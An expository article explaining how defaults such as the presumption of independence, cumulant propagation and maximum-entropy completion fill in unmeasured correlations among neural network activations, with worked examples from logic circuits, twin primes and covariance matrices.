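# Default assumptions about unmeasured correlations inside neural networks

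## What is left unknown when only some correlations are measured?

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which computes a number from the numbers in the layer before it. People study these numbers and the statistical relations among them to learn why a network produces the outputs it does, or how often it will produce a bad one. They almost never have all the relations, because they haven't recorded all the units together or computed most of the relations among three or more units. A conclusion about the whole network therefore rests partly on an assumption about the missing relations. A default is a rule for making that assumption, and different defaults can give very different answers from the same measurements.

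### Activations as random variables

A unit's activation is the number it computes for a given input. Running the network twice on the same input usually produces the same activation, so the randomness comes from the choice of input. Once we specify a distribution of inputs, meaning how likely each input is, every activation becomes a random variable with an average, a spread and some relation to the other activations.

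Researchers use very different input distributions. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use inputs whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers, which simplifies the mathematics. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, use 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from the Pile, a public collection of text. Every statistic below depends on this choice. For example, the correlation between two units is defined only over a stated set of inputs.

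The mean of an activation X, written E[X], is its average over the inputs. The covariance of X and Y is the average product of their deviations from their means:

Cov(X, Y) = E[(X − E[X]) (Y − E[Y])]

The covariance of X with itself is its variance. Correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances), so it lies between −1 and 1. For a layer of n units, the variances and covariances fit in an n-by-n table called the covariance matrix.

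### Zero correlation and independence

Two variables X and Y are independent when knowing one gives no information about the other. Formally, the probability that X = x and Y = y is the product of the two separate probabilities, for every x and y. Independent variables have zero correlation, but variables with zero correlation can still be dependent, because correlation measures only the linear part of a relation. For example, if X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y = X², then X determines Y completely, but their covariance, E[X³] − E[X]E[X²], is zero.

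Jointly Gaussian variables are an exception, because their means and covariances fix the entire distribution, and zero covariance between them does mean independence. How closely real activations match this case has to be measured. Gurnee and colleagues found that most neurons in their language models look roughly Gaussian when examined one at a time, before the network applies its nonlinear function. The few percent that reappear across separately trained models are not Gaussian, since their values are negative most of the time and occasionally very positive. Even for the majority, the finding doesn't establish that the neurons are jointly Gaussian, because variables can each be Gaussian without being jointly Gaussian.

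Relations can also hide from every pair at once. Toss two fair coins, A and B, scoring 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let C be 1 when exactly one of them is heads. This is the exclusive-or function, XOR. Four outcomes are possible:

| A | B | C | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

Any two of the three columns look like two independent fair coin flips, with all four combinations equally likely. The covariance matrix is therefore the same as for three independent flips. But any two of the variables determine the third, and the outcome (1, 1, 1), which three independent flips would produce one time in eight, never occurs. The average product of the three variables' deviations from their means is −1/8, but it would be zero if they were independent. A higher-order dependence is a relation like this one, among three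 or more variables, that doesn't show up in their pairwise correlations.

Schneidman, Still and colleagues express the same point in bits in *Network information and connected correlations*. Each pair of variables in the XOR example shares zero bits of information, but all three together share one. XOR is less of a special case than it looks because, according to *Information-theoretical analysis of the statistical dependencies among three variables* (2015), XOR and its mirror image are the only ways three binary variables can interact purely as a triple. If the pairwise distributions are fixed, the full distribution can vary only in how much XOR it contains.

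Whether language models contain many such triples is unclear. The online post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* reported that simple linear classifiers could read the XOR of two unrelated features from the activations of Meta's language model LLaMA-2-13B. One pair was whether a statement opens with "Alice" and whether it contains "not", and their XOR has no obvious use. A commenter who tried something similar on another model got above 90% accuracy on the two individual features but at most 75% on their XOR. This is weak evidence that the model represents the XOR, because OR agrees with XOR in three of the four possible cases, so a classifier for OR would also reach 75%.

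### Why not measure everything?

Measuring the correlation between every pair of units is often the right choice. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open language model whose 7-billion-parameter version represents each token by 4,096 numbers at each layer. If each number counts as a unit, a layer has 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 pairs, or about 8.4 million. Storing their correlations at four bytes each takes up about 34 megabytes.

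Gurnee and colleagues went well beyond one layer, correlating every neuron in one GPT-2 model with every neuron in four others that differed only in their random starting point. The medium-sized version has 98,304 neurons, so each comparison between two models covers more than 9 billion pairs. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) repeated the comparison on the small version with 5 million tokens. The sampling error of a correlation near zero is roughly one over the square root of the number of samples, or about 0.0004 for 5 million tokens and 0.0001 for 100 million. In practice it is somewhat larger, because neighbouring tokens are not independent. For anyone who can run the network and cares about a particular pair, measuring the correlation is better than assuming it.

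The same 4,096 units form 11.4 billion triples and about 11.7 trillion groups of four. For a single layer, storing one number for each takes 46 gigabytes for the triples and 47 terabytes for the groups of four. Sampling any one triple takes hardly more computation than sampling a pair, but nobody knows beforehand which triples matter. The usual shortcut for measuring pairs also discards the information needed for triples. Gurnee and colleagues kept running sums of each neuron's activations, their squares, and the products of pairs, rather than storing the activations themselves. Once the model has processed the text, those sums give every pairwise correlation but no third-order statistics.

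Even with only a few variables, random sampling can fail to show how often they coincide if the relevant inputs are rare. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, describes a hypothetical detector that flags an output as catastrophic only when three conditions hold together, each of them true for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold for one input in 10¹⁸, and observing this would take roughly that many random inputs. About 3 million samples are enough to estimate the three rates separately, but multiplying them to get the joint rate relies on independence, which in ARC's example comes from an understanding of the network's structure. If the conditions always occurred together, the true rate would be a trillion times higher. A few million samples would probably reveal that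 extreme case, but they could not distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻¹⁸. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gives a more extreme example, in which distinguishing an output probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² for a logical circuit with random inputs takes about 2²⁵⁶ samples.

Correlations can also differ on inputs from a different distribution. In the XOR example, B and C have correlation 0 over all inputs. When A is 0, C is a copy of B and the correlation is 1, and when A is 1, the correlation is −1. Even a perfectly accurate measurement of B and C on a balanced sample would therefore be wrong after a shift in A.

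To correlate two activations, an observer needs both values for the same input, which is why Gurnee and colleagues ran all their models on the same tokens. If one experiment records the first layer on some texts and another records the last layer on other texts, the correlations between the two layers remain unknown, however long the recordings are, because their values can't be paired by input.

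Finally, some methods never run the network. Wu and colleagues estimate a network's average output from its weights and the known statistics of its inputs. They calculate, layer by layer, how the network transforms the means, the covariances and possibly some higher-order statistics called cumulants. In the basic version of their method, each additional order multiplies the computation by roughly the number of units in a layer, so they stop at some order and leave out most of the statistics above it. A larger sample would not fill this gap, because it results from limited computation.

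### Three kinds of gap

These situations leave different things blank, and it helps to keep them apart.

Sometimes the covariances of certain pairs of variables are missing, typically because the variables were recorded separately. This gap is the easiest to notice because it leaves empty cells in the covariance matrix.

Higher-order correlations can be unknown even when every pairwise covariance is known. In the XOR example, the covariance matrix is complete and exact, but it doesn't show that any two of the variables determine the third. Christiano and colleagues identify a version of this problem as a hard case for their theory, in which one must estimate how often x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all true from information about how they interact in pairs. They consider finding a coherent rule for such estimates the largest obstacle to formalizing this kind of reasoning.

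*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) offers a loose illustration from a language model. It extends the sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A plain sum cannot distinguish "Starbucks" from a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature that only occur together, so PolySAE adds terms for pairs and triples of features. The learned weights on these terms had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the features co-occur, compared with 0.82 for ordinary covariances between features. This comparison is only suggestive, because the added terms describe how features combine to rebuild an activation, not their joint probability.

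The remaining gap concerns variables that nobody has identified. The matrix lacks whole rows and columns, and the observer doesn't know which. Suppose nobody knows that A exists. B and C then pass every test of independence, even though A determines on each input whether they agree or disagree. Schneidman and colleagues worked through a case with four binary elements, where a hidden one switches the other three between two modes. Each mode contains only pairwise interactions, but an observer who sees just the three visible elements finds a three-way interaction. Conversely, in a network built purely from three-way interactions, a hidden element can make the visible ones look related in pairs.

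Uncertainty about unmeasured correlations is different from sampling noise. If a correlation of 0.9 is measured on 10,000 inputs, the standard error for Gaussian data is about 0.002, and a hundred times as many inputs would shrink it to 0.0002. The extra inputs would give no information about a pair that was not recorded. Christiano and colleagues make a similar distinction for mathematical guesses. An estimate may be off by chance, and it may also change completely once somebody notices a relation that it ignored. Their probabilities cover only chance error, as does an ordinary error bar.

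### Three activations and an empty cell

The smallest interesting case has three activations, X, Y and Z, each with variance 1. One experiment recorded X and Y and found a correlation of 0.9. Another, on fresh inputs from the same distribution, recorded Y and Z and also found 0.9. Nobody recorded X and Z together. Both samples were large enough that noise can be ignored.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
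| X | 1 | 0.9 | r |
| Y | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Z | r | 0.9 | 1 |

The unknown correlation between X and Z, written r, is also their covariance because both variances are 1. Its value matters when a later computation uses both activations. If a unit in the next layer adds X and Z, the variance of the sum is 2 + 2r, so any prediction of that variance implies a value for r.

The empty cell does not accept just any number between −1 and 1. A completed covariance matrix is feasible if some real distribution could have it, and the test is that no weighted sum of the variables comes out with a negative variance. Three variables of variance 1 cannot all have correlation −1 with each other, for instance: the variance of their sum would be 3 − 6 = −3. In the running example the condition is that

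a² + b² + c² + 1.8ab + 1.8bc + 2r·ac

must not fall below zero for any choice of the weights a, b and c.

The presumption of independence, which for a covariance matrix amounts to zero-filling, sets r to 0 because nobody has given a reason to think X and Z are related. Maximum-entropy completion takes r from the most spread-out distribution that matches the known variances and correlations. The worst-case treatment reports the range of answers across all feasible values of r instead of choosing one.

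## What does it mean to presume independence?

Zero-filling the empty cell is one use of a more general rule for guessing the average of a product. When X and Y are independent,

E[XY] = E[X] E[Y]

To presume independence is to estimate E[XY] as E[X]E[Y] whenever nobody knows of a relation between X and Y. Because Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], this is the same as guessing that the covariance is zero. For two events, it means multiplying their probabilities to estimate the probability that both happen.

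Christiano and colleagues, who named the rule, defend it mainly by symmetry. Someone who must estimate a correlation, and has no more reason to expect a positive value than a negative one, may as well guess zero. This favors zero over other guesses, but it doesn't show that zero is close to the true value.

"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" credits the idea to the mathematician Terence Tao, who in 2012 described two heuristics for number theory. Under the "basic heuristic", events with no obvious reason to be strongly correlated should behave as if they were jointly independent. The "advanced heuristic" treats events that have an obvious correlation, but probably no others, as conditionally independent, meaning unrelated once we know whatever causes the correlation. With both heuristics, the user has to judge what counts as an obvious reason.

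Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2 such as 11 and 13, illustrate both. As with activations, the only randomness is in the choice of input, which here is a whole number x between 1 and N. The chance that x is prime is about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the chance that x + 2 is prime is about the same. If we presume independence, we estimate that the chance of both being prime is about 1/(ln N)², which gives about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes up to N.

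The advanced heuristic then corrects for small divisors. If x is odd, so is x + 2, which doubles the chance that neither is even, from 1/4 to 1/2. The correction for 3 lowers the estimate. For neither number to be a multiple of 3, x must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, which happens 3/9 of the time. Independence would give 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the correction multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The factors for 5 and 7 are 15/16 and 35/36. Together, the factors for all primes multiply the first guess by about 1.32.

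With or without the correction, the estimate grows without limit as N grows, so the heuristic predicts infinitely many twin primes. Proving this is much harder. As of September 2026, the closest proved result, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186, according to the Chinese news report *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！北大数学07级苏炜杰：很震撼* (凤凰网, 2026).

Mathematicians use such guesses all the time. Gowers (2023) argues that probabilistic judgments are essential to searching for proofs efficiently. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument based on presumed independence for more than 75% of the conjectures. That figure measures how often they find such arguments persuasive, which is weaker evidence than a record of correct predictions.

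### Why the guess stays open to revision

The same calculation for x and x + 1 also gives N/(ln N)² pairs of primes, and hence infinitely many. But one of two consecutive numbers is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The rule assigned probability 1 to a false statement because the calculation left out this relation between x and x + 1.

Sometimes the relation we miss by presuming independence is much harder to see. Fermat's last theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For n = 3, Christiano and colleagues calculate that if sums of two cubes were unrelated to cubes, there should be about three solutions with a and b up to a million, and infinitely many in total. In fact there are none. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and further analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from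 a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are no solutions at all. The calculation treated each value of a as an independent chance of finding a solution, but all of those chances depended on the same few small cases.

Most revisions are smaller. For n = 4 the first estimate is a 2.8% chance that any solution exists. Checking a = 6 by hand lowers it to 2.3%, and allowing for solutions that are multiples of smaller ones lowers it to 1.4%. The uneven spacing of fourth powers then raises it to 1.7%, and their remainders after division by 5 raise it to 2.2%. No solution exists, so the last two corrections moved the estimate away from the truth even though they were valid.

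A default can also be accurate for a typical outcome and badly wrong for a rare one. In another of their examples, 15 balls start on the left half of a frictionless pool table, moving in random directions. Treating the balls as independent gives almost exactly a 50% chance that most of them are on the left after 20 seconds, with a small bias towards the left that shrinks exponentially over time. But there is a slight chance that all the balls start out moving almost straight up and down the table, in separate lanes, and at time t still haven't collided or left the left half. The probability of this shrinks only as 1/t¹⁵, so it eventually accounts for most of the bias. The independence calculation misses this case because it gives every pair of balls a new chance to collide at every moment.

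### One shared input in a logic circuit

The simplest version of the rule for a computation is to presume independence at every step. Christiano and colleagues do this for a small circuit of logic gates whose three inputs, z₁, z₂ and z₃, are independent fair coin flips. The question is how often the output is 1. An OR gate gives 1 when at least one of its inputs is 1, an AND gate when both are, and an XOR gate when exactly one is. The following circuit produces the values they report:

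| Gate | Estimated chance of a 1 | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| A = z₁ OR z₂ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| B = z₂ OR z₃ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| S = z₁ XOR z₃ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| P = A AND S | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Q = B AND S | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Output = P XOR Q | 30/64 | 2/8 |

Everything is correct until the last gate, where the rule gives (3/8 × 5/8) + (5/8 × 3/8) = 30/64, or about 47%. But the output is 1 only for the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which is 25% of the time. The rule fails mainly because P and Q share the input S. Whenever S is 0, both are 0, so they agree more often than independent values would.

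The advanced heuristic treats P and Q as independent once S is known. When S is 0, the output is 0. When S is 1, P equals A and Q equals B, and each is 1 with probability 3/4, so under independence exactly one of them is 1 with probability 3/8. The new estimate is 1/2 × 3/8 = 12/64, much closer to the true 16/64.

Suppose we then notice that A and B also share the input z₂. If S and z₂ are both 1, then P and Q are both 1 and the output is 0. If S is 1 and z₂ is 0, which happens a quarter of the time, P equals z₁ and Q equals z₃. If we presume that z₁ and z₃ are independent, the output is 1 in half of these cases, and the estimate becomes 1/4 × 1/2 = 8/64. This is twice as far from the truth as 12/64, even though the observation about z₂ was correct and relevant. The estimate reaches the true value of 16/64 only when we also notice that z₁ and z₃ always differ when S is 1.

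### Propagating means and covariances

Neural networks compute with real numbers, so Christiano and colleagues also consider circuits that add and multiply, with independent Gaussian inputs of mean 0 and variance 1. They describe four methods, each of which goes through the circuit in order and calculates statistics for every new value from those of earlier values.

Mean propagation keeps only the means. The mean of a sum is always the sum of the means, so addition introduces no error. For a product, the method multiplies the means of the two factors, which presumes they are independent. In (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), for example, the factors have means 0 and 1, so the estimate is 0. The product expands to z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ + z₂², whose mean is 1 because z₂² has mean 1 and the other terms have mean 0. The estimate is wrong because z₂ appears in both factors, which makes them correlated.

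Covariance propagation also tracks the covariance of every pair of values. Its estimate of a product's mean is exact if the means and covariance of the factors are exact, because E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y). In the example, the two factors have covariance 1, so the estimate becomes 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, the correct value.

A new difficulty arises with the covariance between the product XY and some other value W, because this depends on all three variables at once. The method assumes that they are jointly Gaussian, which gives

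Cov(XY, W) = E[X] Cov(Y, W) + E[Y] Cov(X, W)

This replaces the assumption that pairs are independent with an assumption about triples, which can also fail. Let M = z₁z₂. M has zero covariance with z₁ and with z₂, although together they determine it, as two coins determine their XOR. The mean of M² is 1. If a circuit computes M² as M × M, covariance propagation gets the right answer because it has already calculated that M has variance 1. If the circuit computes the same function as (M × z₁) × z₂, the formula gives a covariance of 0 between M × z₁ and z₂, and the estimate is 0.

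A circuit with n values has about n²/2 pairs, and sparse covariance propagation saves work by tracking the covariances of only some of them. An "argument" in this method is a list of pairs to track, and every other covariance is treated as zero. For (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), the list must contain the variance of z₂, the covariance of 1 + z₂ with z₂, and the covariance of 1 + z₂ with z₁ + z₂. If any of these is missing, the estimate goes back to 0. Different people's arguments can be combined by merging their lists, and as the list grows, the estimate approaches that of full covariance propagation.

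How much accuracy is lost by presuming independence depends on the circuit. In a network with two linear layers of m units each, the variance of one output is a sum of m³ terms. Tracking about m covariances between the intermediate units captures about m² of those terms. The omitted terms may be negligible if, for example, correlations fade quickly as units get further apart in some natural order.

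### Cumulants and n-way interactions

To go beyond pairs, we need a way to measure what a group of variables adds to its smaller subgroups. Cumulants, written κ, do this. Their definition uses partitions, which are ways of splitting a set into groups:

E[X₁X₂…Xₙ] = the sum, over all partitions of the n variables, of the product of the cumulants of the groups

With one variable there is one partition, so κ(X) = E[X]. Two variables can stay together or be separate, so E[XY] = κ(X, Y) + κ(X)κ(Y), and κ(X, Y) must be the covariance. Three variables have five partitions:

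E[XYZ] = κ(X, Y, Z) + κ(X, Y)κ(Z) + κ(X, Z)κ(Y) + κ(Y, Z)κ(X) + κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z)

Rearranging gives the third-order cumulant:

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z]

This equals the average product of the three variables' deviations from their means, which was −1/8 in the XOR example.

If X and Y are independent, every cumulant that involves both of them and no other variable is zero, including those that repeat a variable, such as κ(X, X, Y). The converse holds for bounded variables. Christiano and colleagues extend this to larger groups by saying that n variables have "no n-way interactions" if every cumulant that involves all of them, and no other variables, is zero. Their default is to presume no n-way interactions until somebody notices one. For two variables, this is ordinary independence. For three variables with known covariances, it gives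 the same guess for E[XYZ] as a joint Gaussian, because all cumulants of a Gaussian above the second order are zero.

Cumulant propagation applies this default throughout a circuit. It tracks cumulants up to some chosen order, or only those on a list, and sets the rest to zero. The exact formula for the covariance of a product is

Cov(XY, W) = κ(X, Y, W) + E[X] Cov(Y, W) + E[Y] Cov(X, W)

and covariance propagation simply leaves out the first term. In the example with M = z₁z₂, the missing cumulant κ(M, z₁, z₂) is 1. Including it corrects the estimate for (M × z₁) × z₂ from 0 to 1.

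Wu and colleagues adapted this method to neural networks. A layer's weighted sums cause little trouble, because the cumulants of a weighted sum follow exactly from those of its parts. The nonlinear function φ that each unit then applies is harder. If X and Y are jointly Gaussian with covariance c, then

Cov(φ(X), φ(Y)) = a₁b₁c + a₂b₂c²/2 + a₃b₃c³/6 + …

where aₖ and bₖ are the averages of φ's k-th derivative over the distributions of X and Y. In a random network with n units per layer, the covariance of two different units is typically around 1/√n, or about 0.06 for 256 units, so the later terms soon become tiny. But when X and Y are the same unit, c is its variance, which does not shrink in wider networks, and cutting the series short leaves a lasting error. The second-order version of the method therefore calculates variances exactly under the Gaussian assumption and uses the shortened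 series only for pairs of different units. With such adjustments, cumulant propagation can beat random sampling on wide random networks.

### What should a good estimator do?

These methods are attempts at what Christiano and colleagues call a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. A proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof or disproof, but a heuristic estimator always returns a number, even with no arguments at all. They want it to have six properties:

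- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear, so the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Proofs count. For any proof that X is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate of X from being negative, whatever other arguments come with it.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.
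- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

The fourth and sixth properties are informal, since nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "reason" precisely enough for a program to use. The second rules out estimating a quantity by proving upper and lower bounds on it and guessing the midpoint. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and nothing more can be proved about them. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so the four estimates should add up to 1. The midpoint method gives 1/2 for each, which adds up to 2.

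In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. They chose not to require every argument to improve the estimate, for the reason the logic circuit illustrates. Selectively chosen arguments can cause much larger errors. For example, the sum of 100 numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, has a standard deviation of 10, but someone who reveals only the positive numbers, about 50 of them, can push the estimate to about 50.

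Letting an opponent answer is not enough to fix this. Suppose a third of the numbers are +2 and the rest are −1, so the expected sum is zero. If one debater reveals a +2 and the other reveals a −1 each round, the estimate rises by 1 per round until the +2s run out. Sparse covariance propagation has the same problem, because someone who lists only positive covariances will inflate the estimated variance of a sum. An estimator cannot correct for this without information about how people chose the arguments.

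### Impossible variances

According to Christiano and colleagues, cumulant propagation has all of the six properties except respect for proofs. For example, the square of a real number is never negative, but the method can give a negative estimate for the average of a square.

The three activations with an empty cell are their example. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes X − 2Y + Z. Its variance is

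Var(X − 2Y + Z) = 1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2r = −1.2 + 2r

Zero-filling sets r to 0 and gives a variance of −1.2, which is impossible. X and Z are each so strongly correlated with Y that they must also be correlated with each other. Setting r to 0 is therefore a definite claim about the missing cell, and the measured correlations contradict it. The next step of the calculation may need the standard deviation, but −1.2 has no real square root.

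The error can grow with the number of variables. Suppose the activations in a chain of length m each have variance 1, neighbouring pairs have correlation 0.9, and all the unmeasured correlations are set to zero. If the next unit alternately adds and subtracts the activations, its estimated variance is m − 1.8(m − 1), which is −2.2 for five activations and −78.2 for a hundred. Maximum-entropy completion avoids this problem and gives about 1 for five activations.

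Unmeasured higher-order correlations can lead to similarly impossible estimates even when every covariance is known. Suppose exactly one of three events always happens, each with probability 1/3. No two happen together, so each covariance is 0 − 1/9 = −1/9. If we presume there is no three-way interaction, the estimated probability that all three happen is 1/27 + 3 × (−1/9 × 1/3) = −2/27.

With a single variable, the gap can be enormous. Christiano and colleagues take an X with mean 0, variance 1, a fourth cumulant of 100, and third and fifth cumulants of 0. The sixth is unknown, so the method sets it to 0. The partition formula then gives E[X⁶] = 15 + 15 × 100 = 1,515. They use this to estimate the average of a square:

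E[(100X − X³)²] = 10,000 E[X²] − 200 E[X⁴] + E[X⁶]

The printed answer, −8,485, comes from setting E[X⁴] to 100. But a fourth cumulant of 100 makes E[X⁴] equal to 103, because the variance contributes another 3, so the correct figure is −9,085. The conclusion is the same either way. Any real distribution with these lower cumulants must have a sixth cumulant of at least 9,094, so the default of zero is not even a rough approximation.

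### Why not replace negative estimates with zero?

Christiano and colleagues reject truncation, which means reporting 0 whenever a quantity that cannot be negative gets a negative estimate. They reject it partly because it discards information, since estimates of −1.2 and −78.2 both become 0. Truncation also assumes that the unknown terms exactly cancel the known ones, which would be a strange coincidence.

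In the running example, truncation gives an impossible answer. A variance of 0 for X − 2Y + Z implies r = 0.6, but if r were 0.6, the variance of X − 1.8Y + Z would be −0.04. Truncation also makes the estimates inconsistent with each other, because the same zero-filled table gives X + Z a variance of 2, which implies r = 0. Finally, truncation avoids a negative variance but gives up linearity, since the truncated variance no longer equals the sum of the estimates of its terms.

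Another option is to ignore the covariances that cause problems. Suppose A, B, C and D have mean 0, with Cov(A, B) = Cov(C, D) = 1 and the other covariances zero. The partition formula with no four-way interaction gives E[ABCD] = 1. Ignoring the covariances gives 0, which is safe but discards the only evidence available. If an estimator can ignore any argument that might cause problems, it is hard to say which arguments it should still use.

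When all the covariances can be computed, a better solution is to track every pair, which takes time proportional to n² and leaves no empty cells. This doesn't help with X and Z, which nobody recorded together. For higher-order cumulants, Christiano and colleagues know of no fix that avoids an exponential increase in computation.

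## What does maximum entropy fill in?

Maximum entropy fills in the missing covariance using every measurement in the table, not just a default of zero that ignores the other cells. The value comes from a complete distribution that matches all the measurements, so the impossible variances no longer occur.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a variable with finitely many possible values, it is

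H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

where the sum runs over the values x. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits. For a continuous variable, an integral replaces the sum.

In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, Jaynes (1957) proposed choosing the distribution with the most entropy among all those that agree with what we know. He called this choice "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Philosophers dispute whether being noncommittal is a good enough reason to believe the chosen distribution.

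Suppose a unit outputs 0, 1 or 2, and we know only that its average output is 0.5. Many distributions fit:

| P(0) | P(1) | P(2) | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 | 1.30 |

The last row has the most entropy of any distribution with this average. Its probabilities fall by the same factor, 0.434, at each step.

### Why the answer is always an exponential

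That constant factor is no accident. Suppose we know the averages of some functions f₁, …, fₘ of the variables, such as f₁(x) = x for a mean. To maximize the entropy while holding these averages fixed, we give each one a multiplier λ and set the derivative with respect to every p(x) to zero:

−log p(x) − 1 + λ₀ + λ₁f₁(x) + … + λₘfₘ(x) = 0

Solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = exp(λ₁f₁(x) + … + λₘfₘ(x)) / Z

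Here Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the multipliers take whatever values reproduce the known averages. In the example, exp(λ₁) is 0.434. The exponent contains one term for each known average and no other terms.

To check that p really is the maximum, let q be any other distribution with the same averages. Since log p(x) is a constant plus a weighted sum of the f's, it has the same average under q as under p. It follows that

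H(p) − H(q) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x))

The right-hand side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly p approximates q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So p has more entropy than any rival. (The same calculation gives p a guarantee against the worst case, under one way of scoring predictions.)

### Three kinds of measurement

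If we know only how each variable behaves by itself, each term in the exponent of the maximum entropy distribution involves a single variable. The exponential of a sum is a product, so p(x, y, z) = p(x)p(y)p(z), which means the variables are independent. Maximum entropy and the presumption of independence therefore give the same default here.

If we know the means, variances and all the covariances of real-valued variables, the exponent of the maximum entropy distribution is a quadratic with terms in xᵢ, xᵢ² and xᵢxⱼ, so the distribution is Gaussian. Christiano and colleagues give this as the simplest justification for treating triples as jointly Gaussian in covariance propagation. The defaults still agree here, because a Gaussian's cumulants above second order are all zero.

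They come apart for units that are either on (1) or off (0). The same measurements then give

p(x) = exp(Σ hᵢxᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ) / Z

with one h for each unit and one J for each pair. This is the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets and neuroscientists have since tested on living neurons. Its third-order cumulants are usually not zero.

For example, suppose that three units are each on for 10% of inputs, and that each pair is on together for 5%. How often are all three on? The measurements leave one number free, and the Ising form supplies the missing equation:

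P(111) P(100) P(010) P(001) = P(000) P(110) P(101) P(011)

Solving it gives 0.037, compared with 0.013 if we presume that there is no three-way interaction.

| Default | Chance that all three are on | Chance that one is on, given that the other two are |
|---|---|---|
| Full independence, ignoring the pairs | 0.001 | 10% |
| No three-way interaction | 0.013 | 26% |
| Maximum entropy | 0.037 | 74% |

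Both of the last two rows fit the measurements, so the data can't show which is right. If one unit is on, the chance that another is on is 50%. If the third unit is also on, that chance falls to 26% under the cumulant default, which is odd because all the pairs are positively correlated. Under maximum entropy it rises to 74%, because each active unit multiplies the odds for the others by the same factor, about 7.9.

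When exactly one of three events always happens, maximum entropy also corrects the probability that all three happen from −2/27 to 0. Every distribution that fits the pairwise data gives 0 here, because no two of the events ever happen together. Maximum entropy doesn't help with XOR, where every pairwise coupling J is zero and the impossible outcome (1, 1, 1) still gets a probability of 1/8.

### Zeros in the precision matrix

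In 1972, the statistician Arthur Dempster worked out how to fill in missing covariances, a method he called covariance selection. His completion has a zero in the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix, wherever the covariance is unmeasured. This is because only measured pairs contribute a term xᵢxⱼ to the exponent of the maximum entropy distribution, and in a Gaussian the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ is minus the corresponding entry of the precision matrix.

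Ferrante and Pavon (2010), in *Matrix Completion by the Principle of Parsimony*, admit that putting the zeros in the precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix) may at first look less natural than putting them in the covariance matrix itself. If two jointly Gaussian variables have zero covariance, they are independent, whereas a zero in the precision matrix means they are independent given all the other variables (Uhler, 2017, *Gaussian Graphical Models*).

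Another way to reach the same answer is through the determinant of the covariance matrix Σ. The entropy of a Gaussian with n variables, using natural logarithms, is

H = ½ log det Σ + ½ n(1 + log 2π)

The entropy depends on the missing cells only through the determinant, so maximizing the entropy means maximizing the determinant. Grone, Johnson and colleagues (1984) proved in *Positive Definite Completions of Partial Hermitian Matrices* that if the table has any completion in which every weighted sum of the variables has a positive variance, exactly one such completion has the largest determinant. It is also the only such completion whose inverse has zeros in all the unmeasured cells.

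For the three activations with an empty cell, the determinant is

det Σ = −0.62 + 1.62r − r²

At r = 0 this is negative, which is another sign that zero-filling has gone wrong. The maximum is at r = 0.81, the product of the two measured correlations. This raises the variance of X − 2Y + Z from −1.2 to 0.42. The precision matrix has its zeros in the expected place:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
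| X | 5.26 | −4.74 | 0 |
| Y | −4.74 | 9.53 | −4.74 |
| Z | 0 | −4.74 | 5.26 |

It helps to split X and Z into a part that Y predicts and a remainder:

X = 0.9Y + U, Z = 0.9Y + V

U and V each have variance 0.19 and are uncorrelated with Y. The covariance of X and Z is 0.81 + Cov(U, V), so maximum entropy amounts to setting Cov(U, V) to zero. This is Tao's advanced heuristic, which is to use the known correlation and presume independence for the rest. Christiano and colleagues think 0.81 is quite likely the right guess in this case.

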